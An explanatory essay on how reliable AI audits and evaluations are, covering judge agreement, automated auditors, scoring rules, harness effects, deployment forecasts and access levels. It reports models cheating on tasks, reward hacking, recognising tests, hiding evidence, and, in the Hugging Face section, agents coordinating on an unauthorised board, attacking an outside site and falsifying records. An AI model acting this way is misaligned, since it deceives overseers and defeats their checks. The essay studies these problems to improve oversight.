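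High internal consistency has the same limitation. In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) had DeepSeek-Chat V3 score AI responses on nine dimensions, using six questions for each. At first, the six answers about how responses handled complexity were almost unrelated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.008. After the researchers rewrote the questions, every dimension had an alpha of at least 0.77. But one model did all the scoring, so these figures don't show whether another judge would agree with it.

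A panel of judges doesn't remove a bias that its members share. If all three judges in the invented example preferred long answers, models that write at length would score higher with each of them. The formula would count those higher scores as a real difference between models, and the coefficient would rise. Using judges from different developers partly addresses this. Anand found that open-weight judges (those whose weights anyone can download) disagreed about twice as much across model families as within them, so three judges from one family provide less of a check than three from different families.

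Researchers usually check for shared bias by comparing AI judges with people. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the human judgments are often a poor standard too, because studies give annotators vague or inconsistent instructions. Their example is SummEval, a set of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies had AI judges choose between two summaries or rate one at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency. A low correlation between the AI and human ratings could therefore come from the judge or from the changed task.

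### Do errors compound?

Caban's August 2026 paper on evaluating agents multiplies the validity kept at each stage. This is correct if validity means the share of variance that reflects the construct, and if each stage adds independent error. Suppose the construct has a variance of 1 across agents, and the choice of tasks adds enough error that the construct accounts for 70 per cent of the total variance. The total is then 1/0.70, or 1.43. If the simulated users add enough error that this total makes up 80 per cent of the next one, and the judge adds enough that the result makes up 75 per cent of the last, the final total is 1.43/(0.80 × 0.75), or 2.38. The construct accounts for 1/2.38 of it, which is the 42 per cent Caban gets by multiplying the three shares. Such a score would still correlate with the construct at √0.42, or 0.65, so the loss looks much worse as a share of variance than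 as a correlation.

The multiplication works only if each figure is a share of the variance that the previous stage passed on. Caban proposes measuring the simulation stage with an intraclass correlation and the judging stage with kappa, but kappa is not a share of variance.

The errors also have to be independent for the product to be a reasonable guess. Caban points out that when one developer's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, shared biases can push true validity below the product. But errors can also cancel. If the simulated users lower an agent's success rate by nine points and a lenient judge raises it by nine, the reported rate is correct. So the product isn't an upper limit in general, although Caban presents it as one.

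He also could not complete the calculation for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Three of the four benchmarks involved use a single fixed rule for scoring, so there is no second rater to compare it with. Such a rule gives the same output the same score every time, even when it passes an agent that did nothing. The fourth benchmark relies partly on an AI grader, and nobody has published a comparison of that grader with human graders.

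Caban's own survey of 55 papers is a small test of whether repeating an assessment gives the same result. Caban coded the papers, and three AI models then coded them independently. All four raters largely agreed on which papers reported no chance-corrected statistic, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less on whether a paper's statistic suited its design. Depending on the rater, between 60.7 and 84.4 per cent of the papers were at fault. Caban's headline figure of about 80 per cent is near the top of that range, so a second surveyor could easily have published a lower figure.

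### An automated auditor in different conditions

An automated auditor is an AI model that probes another model and reports on its behaviour. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, it makes up the test as it goes along. In Petri, a leading tool of this kind, the auditor invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer environment. The target model responds, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour being tested.

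*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much audit results depend on what the auditor has read beforehand. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 acted as auditors, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some auditors got no extra material, some got the code of a real software project to make their scenarios more realistic, and some got the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target's behaviour on it. Three other models acted as judges.

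The largest effects were on reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. The table gives average scores, nearly all from 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Software project | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
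| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could therefore seem to behave very well or very badly, depending on who audited it and what the auditor had read. The transcripts account for little of this difference. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, so the auditors had probably learned from the abstract what kind of behaviour to provoke. The increase disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking. The reduction from supplying code was more robust and recurred in three of the four pairs, although that experiment used a library of software projects rather than a single project.

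Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change because the user insists). But the ranking of models could still change. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher for sycophancy than Grok 4.5, at 5.7 to 3.4. With the software project, Grok 4.5 scored higher, at 5.0 to 4.1. The second gap is small enough to be due to chance, but a buyer who saw only one of these audits would not know that the order was in doubt.

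The judges' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75) was below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Averaging three judges' scores reduces the effect of their random disagreements, but the study did not compare the judges with people.

If the judges were correct, the score of 9.1 is good evidence that Grok 4.5 will cheat in some circumstances, and a later score of 1.3 would not refute that claim. Neither score estimates how often the model cheats in ordinary work. Slater and colleagues suggest that researchers try several auditor models in a pilot, and the spread in their scores would give readers a rough margin of error.

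Two teams could also report very different failure rates for the same chatbot because only one of them had AI assistance. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in shopping chatbots, with and without AI agents to suggest attacks and assess the replies. Their attacks had an average success rate of 4.0 per cent without the agents and 14.2 per cent with them. The agents' suggestions influenced what people tried next, and people often accepted the agents' assessments with little change.

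### Faults in the audit's own code

Some differences between audits come from mistakes that nobody can see in the results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for such mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which used two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They edited each question and measured how the score changed. Rewording or reformatting a question should not change the score, but changing the attribute the question is about should, at least on some benchmarks. They divided the score change from editing the attribute by the larger of the changes from rewording and reformatting. A high ratio suggested that the benchmark was responding to its subject rather than its wording.

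They found five kinds of failure:

- Some edits never reached the model. The code changed the format labels in one file, but the scoring program built its prompts in another, so every format edit on two benchmarks had no effect.
- A program that searched for answers in the model's text could read only 44 per cent of Qwen's replies on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong.
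- The scoring sometimes departed from the benchmark's own method. In one case the team introduced this fault while repairing the missing edits, and the measured effect of rewording fell to exactly zero.
- The calculation of uncertainty treated the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated, which made the margins of error too wide.
- The ratio did not suit every benchmark. BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when the social group changes, so a low ratio could mean either a fair model or a broken test.

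Faults of this kind can make a result look better. Suppose changing the subject moves a score by 0.20 and rewording moves it by 0.10, which gives a ratio of 2. If a fault keeps the reworded text from reaching the model, the measured effect of rewording is zero. The team's formula then substitutes a minimum of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, and the ratio becomes 20.

The researchers proposed six checks that a result should pass before anyone treats it as confirmed, and applied them to the ten pairs of model and benchmark. Three pairs were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed a numerical check, and two counted as exploratory. No pair could have been confirmed, because a pair had to pass all six checks and two of them (one for whether the ratio suits the benchmark and one for faults introduced during repairs) existed only as proposals. The lack of confirmed results is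 therefore not evidence that the benchmarks are bad. The more informative result is that eight of the ten pairs fell short for other reasons.

These faults show why a second auditor who reruns the first auditor's code may reproduce its errors exactly. Writing new code from the published description would be a stronger check, and a disagreement between the two programs would at least show where to look for errors. Two small models and 200 questions per benchmark are too small a sample to establish how common these faults are elsewhere.

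### One model, several headline scores

The choice of scoring rule can affect a result more than any other source of error. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

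METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because the exclusion removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate, 5 to 40 hours, contained neither of the other two estimates. A confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about the scoring rule, so a reader who saw only the 5-to-40-hour interval would greatly underestimate how far another auditor's estimate could be from METR's.

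All three rules are open to objection. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success rewards something other than the skill being tested. METR considered none of the figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

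GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, the software that presents the test to a model and carries its moves back. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The other preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

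The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the other. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent respectively.

OpenAI had already shown the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that these settings are closer to how people use its products. That argument supports using them to predict how Astra will perform for a customer, but not to compare Astra with a model tested on the standard harness.

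TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels, so a second tester can at least choose the right one to check.

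### What a second auditor would need

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary to accompany an audit report. The summary covers six features of the audit, and auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The researchers scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each feature. The middle column of the table below applies the features to the problems of repeating an audit.

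| Feature | What a second auditor would need | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise and background; the model and version of any automated auditor | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The version of the system; the claim they tested; the changes that would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Questions, prompts, harness and number of runs; the judges and their instructions; the rule for cheating and refusals | 1.15 |
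| Access and resources | Whether safety filters were on; time, money and computing power; any material the auditor read first | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work; how to report an error | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports disclosed anything about access and resources, and only three disclosed anything about how the auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a careless audit could still score well if its report described it fully. Many of the reports also came from developers testing their own models. Practice has improved in places since then. For example, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access METR had and discloses that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

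A card describes the work, but a second auditor also needs the data. With each judge's score for each answer, anyone could estimate the variances in the formula above and work out whether the audit needed more questions or more judges. With a list of the runs METR marked as cheating, another evaluator could dispute individual cases and recalculate the time horizon. The practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted to know what the auditors had covered, to replay a successful attack after a repair, and to see evaluations of the auditing agents.

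If an auditor publishes everything, developers can train on the questions and attackers can copy the attacks. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details. An auditor could also give a second auditor the complete questions and transcripts in confidence and publish the rest. The second auditor would still need the version of the system that the first one tested, so the developer would have to keep it available until somebody has repeated the work.

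## Do audit results predict how a system behaves in use?

Two auditors can use the same questions, agree on every score and still be wrong about how a system behaves in use. Personnel psychologists check whether a test predicts behavior by collecting criterion evidence, such as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. Similarly, an auditor could test a chatbot before its release, forecast how often it will give dangerous advice, and then compare the forecast with how often it does so in real conversations.

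Auditors very rarely check whether their results predict how a system behaves in use. They would need logs of real use, which developers keep private, and a definition of failure that works as well on rambling conversations as on test questions. Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in realistic tasks, but those tasks were also tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results are informative about settings other than the one tested.

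Selection makes the evidence harder to read even where it exists. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, most of whom did well on the test. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.50 and u = 0.50, this comes to 0.28. The same problem arises when developers hold back models with bad results, so a weak correlation among released models would not show that a test is useless.

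### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has published one of the few studies that compare forecasts of a model's behaviour with its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After release, the same grader counted instances of the same kinds in real conversations with the new model.

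Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the method's accuracy, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others, and any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate highly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the release. Overall, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

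The simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed. When the rate of a banned kind of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got the direction right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, every forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate.

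The same grader scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour it cannot recognise would be missing from both, and the forecast would look correct. The study also left out business customers, programmers using the model through its API, and conversations with attached files. Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's logs, but they could try the same approach with public data. Forecasts made from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were weaker but still informative.

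### What a clean result rules out

Most auditors have only the test result, and the best they can report is no failures at all. If a system fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. A system that fails once in every 100 uses would pass such an audit about one time in twenty, and would then fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. An auditor would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure in a million.

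The calculation also assumes that the auditor sampled trials at random from real use. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's conversations are long exchanges with someone in distress, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fifth of those and in no others. Its failure rate is 0.4 per cent. An auditor who asks only short, single questions will never see a failure. After 30,000 questions she would report an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.01 per cent, a fortieth of the true rate, and her large sample would make readers more likely to believe it.

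Sets of deliberately difficult questions expose failures efficiently, but a failure rate of 30 per cent on such a set does not show how often users ask similar questions. An auditor who knows how common each kind of conversation is can test each kind separately and weight the results. In the example, 300 trials without a failure with users in distress would put an upper limit of 1 per cent on that group's failure rate. Because the group accounts for 2 per cent of conversations, it would contribute at most 200 failures per million conversations. The weights have to come from usage data, so the developer would have to share at least the totals for each kind of conversation.

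### One model through two interfaces

Even with the right questions, an auditor may test a different system from the one people use. Evaluators usually send questions through an API, while most people use an app or a website, which adds instructions, filters and search tools. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant by both routes, with and without web search, three times each. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

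| Benchmark | API, no search | ChatGPT website, no search | API, with search | ChatGPT website, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Search lowered accuracy in every comparison. On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the website without search but lower with it. If a regulator required 85 per cent on SafetyBench, the model would pass through either interface without search and fail through both with it. The differences between interfaces are smaller than the effect of search, and on BBQ chance could explain them. Encarnación and colleagues write that, without search, the website's answers on SafetyBench were roughly half as likely to be correct as the API's. This misreads an odds ratio of 0.53, since the website answered 85.9 per cent of questions correctly and the API 88.5 per cent.

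Some of the disagreement between interfaces is ordinary variation from run to run. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question differed 4.3 per cent of the time, two website answers 8.2 per cent, and an API answer and a website answer 10.3 per cent. The interface therefore adds to the variation, but accounts for only a small part of it. The model declined to answer six times, on four questions, and did not refuse any of them every time, so a single run cannot establish that a safeguard works.

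The study covers one model during one week, and the researchers used the website without logging in. Customers with accounts, saved preferences and long conversations might get answers that differ more from the API's. A test with fixed answer options can also hide many of the differences that would matter in advice or conversation. Even when the website and the API gave the same answer, their explanations and the web pages they cited were usually different.

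### From test scores to effects on people

A model's answers could be as good in use as in the test and still make little difference to what people achieve. To measure that difference, researchers need a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system. A difference in results can then come only from the system or from chance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives five principles for these trials. The outcome should reflect the ability in question, not a convenient substitute. The groups should differ only in their access to the AI system. This condition fails if people in the control group use AI on the side or if the developer updates the model halfway through. The researchers should say which people, tasks and settings their result applies to, collect enough data to support it,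 and publish enough detail for others to check it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025. Leading models had already outscored experts on written biology tests. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

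Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The trial is strong evidence against a gain of 15 percentage points, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better. It is much weaker evidence about the ratio of the two success rates, because the interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

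The trial also showed signs of a modest benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that success was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Despite the models' high test scores, the trial did not find the large effect experts expected, but it does not rule out that the models helped.

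Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. Some of the skill is also manual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better, so more practice with AI might not have helped.

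By the guidelines' standards, the trial handled contamination well. Four people in the control group admitted occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. However, participants gained access to two new models partway through, so the result does not describe any single model. The result is also dated, because in June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on three of SecureBio's biology benchmarks than any model SecureBio had tested before, according to the organization's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The trial does not show whether novices would get more out of that model, and its main lesson is that this cannot be inferred from the new benchmark scores.

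### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens criterion evidence because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic from 2025 and 2026 and found that models showed evaluation awareness far more often in traditional evaluations than in the simulated deployment, where the rate was close to that in real conversations. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment in June 2026. NPR reports that Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to observe models that believe nobody is watching.

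A clean result can mean much less if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test cases and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of 300 clean trials then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If it recognises every case, the audit sets no upper bound. Recognition alone does not prove that the model behaves differently, so an auditor has to compare otherwise similar cases that the model did and did not take for tests.

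Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem with job applicants who answer questionnaires to look good. They detect exaggeration with items such as "I have never told a lie", and they compare applicants with people who have nothing to gain. Auditors can borrow the second method by comparing a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use.

The comparison fails in several ways. An applicant always knows that she is taking a test, so psychologists only have to ask how much she exaggerates. A model has to infer that it is being tested from the test material, so an auditor can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use, as Williams and colleagues did. Applicants also mostly distort what they say about themselves, whereas a model can change the behaviour the auditor is trying to sample. A closer parallel is the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected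 an emissions test and cut emissions until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers designed that software to cheat, but a model might learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

Exaggeration is less of a problem when comparing job applicants than when auditing a single model. If all applicants exaggerate by about the same amount, the best ones still rank highest, so the employer can rely on the ranking. An auditor deciding whether one chatbot is safe enough needs its actual failure rate, which a ranking doesn't provide. However, an auditor can test a model on a thousand slight variations of the same scenario without it remembering earlier attempts, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

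METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice anything worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that a falling rate of misbehaviour could mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour, and we cannot tell which from a test score alone.

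### Tests before the Hugging Face attack

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. On 7 July, OpenAI started the runs in which its agents later attacked Hugging Face. Because these dates are so close, the incident offers a rare chance to compare an outside evaluation with what happened next.

The evaluation had found the same kind of behaviour that appeared in the attack on Hugging Face. METR reported that the model cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour and that, according to OpenAI, it had also tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the attack also grew out of cheating. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other shared an unauthorised message board, where they looked for ways to fool the program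 that would score them. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

METR's findings did not predict the scale of the incident or the cooperation between agents. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident". METR had focused more on what the model could do than on what it tended to do. An evaluation of agents working alone could not have shown how hundreds of them would behave together.

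METR had also evaluated a different model from the one mainly responsible for the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and only about 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is therefore a weak test of METR's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a clear example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, because an accurate report on the public model gave no assurance about the company.

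The best warnings of the Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's own records. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June some gained administrator access to an internal software store. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. This fits employers' long-held assumption that past conduct in a similar job predicts future conduct better than a test does. However, such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and outsiders do not know how many similar signs led to no incident.

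The incident is weaker evidence of how the models behave with ordinary customers, because it happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* states that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The evaluation's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, which gave the agents a reason to cheat. The agents also knew that a program would score them, and many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. A model that knows it is being tested can therefore behave worse as well as better, depending on what it thinks the test rewards.

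Wijk and colleagues could not say whether better tests would have prevented the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. A developer can change those conditions by altering the model, its instructions, its tools or its filters, or by offering it to a new group of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

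Linking an audit's expiry to the model's version number is not enough. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they did when the next model arrived. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions and changes in what people ask may each explain part of this. Encarnación and colleagues point out that companies also update their products between numbered versions without telling anyone. Their own study used an API name ending in "latest", so someone who repeats it under that name may be testing a different model.

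Repeating audits on fixed dates guards against changes that nobody announces, but the interval between audits has to be short. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. GPT-5.6 Sol's release and the attack on Hugging Face both happened between the two rounds.

Rechecking a system after an update takes less work than a new audit but still requires a fair amount of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an update had doubled a failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, an auditor would need about 2,300 conversations with each version. Detecting a doubling from a rate ten times lower would take about ten times as many. Automated tests can run that many conversations but trials with human participants cannot, so evidence about effects on people will usually come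 from an earlier version of the model.

### Holding back a release

Defenders of testing before release can accept most of these limits because, they argue, a developer deciding whether to delay a release needs less certainty than a customer who wants a guarantee that the model is safe. Suppose 10 models in 100 are unsafe, and a mediocre test flags 6 of those 10 along with 4 of the 90 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is ample reason to delay its release. A model that passes still has about a 4 per cent chance of being unsafe, which may be too high for a hospital.

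Capability tests can sometimes support a reassuring conclusion too. If skilled evaluators with the safety filters off cannot get a model to do something dangerous, ordinary users probably cannot either. This argument holds only if the evaluators brought out everything the model can do and the model did not deliberately do badly. METR thinks that, for current models, limited capability does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. But METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol from its own tests, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

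Delaying a release has drawbacks too, and a bad audit result can be as unrepresentative as a good one. A model might fail only in a scenario so contrived that no user would create it. The laboratory trial suggests that benchmark scores can greatly overstate how much a model helps a novice, so a developer who relied on them alone might withhold a useful product for little gain in safety. Still, because the developer can test again, a mistaken delay is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release, particularly once a model's weights are public.

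Developers usually repair a model that fails and then test it again, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR. The second result is weaker evidence than the first if the questions are the same. A developer who trains a model to stop giving 20 particular dangerous answers will see a better score whether or not the model has improved on the thousands of similar questions that users ask. An auditor can prevent this misleading improvement by withholding some questions from the developer and using them in the second test.

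## How much more does an auditor find with deeper access?

A developer can train a model to do well on a known set of questions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Both problems would be smaller if an auditor could look inside the model and see how it arrived at its answers. Researchers have long argued that auditors need this access, and have recently begun to measure how much more auditors find with it.

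### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that appears only in unusual conditions. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. She can also train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back, or examine its activations for signs of what it has inferred about a user.

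Activations could in principle provide evidence that a model lacks a fault, as well as help an auditor find one. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and report that she saw no flattery. If a white-box auditor found no difference in the activations between conservative and liberal users, she would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adjust its answers to their politics. But a capable chatbot's activations probably do differ with users' politics, and finding that difference would not show that the chatbot flatters them.

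The paper treats access to documents and staff as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, training data, the developer's own test results, and help from its engineers. White-box access includes none of these, so an auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know that staff had already seen it misbehave. The best warnings of the Hugging Face attack, for example, were in OpenAI's records. Documents also help an auditor decide what to test. If she learns that the people who supplied a model's training data were an unrepresentative group, she knows which biases to test for first.

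Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access carries less risk for the developer than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system actually behaves. The last advantage holds only if the auditor tests the same system that customers use and the system does not recognise the test. Casper and colleagues surveyed what each kind of access makes possible, but did not measure how many more faults auditors would find with deeper access.

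### Access, data and compute on three tasks

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources together: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries she could make, and how much computing power she had to analyse the answers. A small neural network, which they call a probe, stood in for the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on others.

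At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the numerical scores behind the output, and further levels added activations one layer at a time, working back from the output towards the input. More computing power meant a larger probe. After testing every combination, the researchers drew curves through those that performed equally well. A sloping curve means an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If the curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

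| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
| Size of probe (parameters) | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | 1,200–30,000 |
| Gain from deeper access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one layer of activations, then by 0.01 or less per layer |
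| Gain from more queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Some, up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

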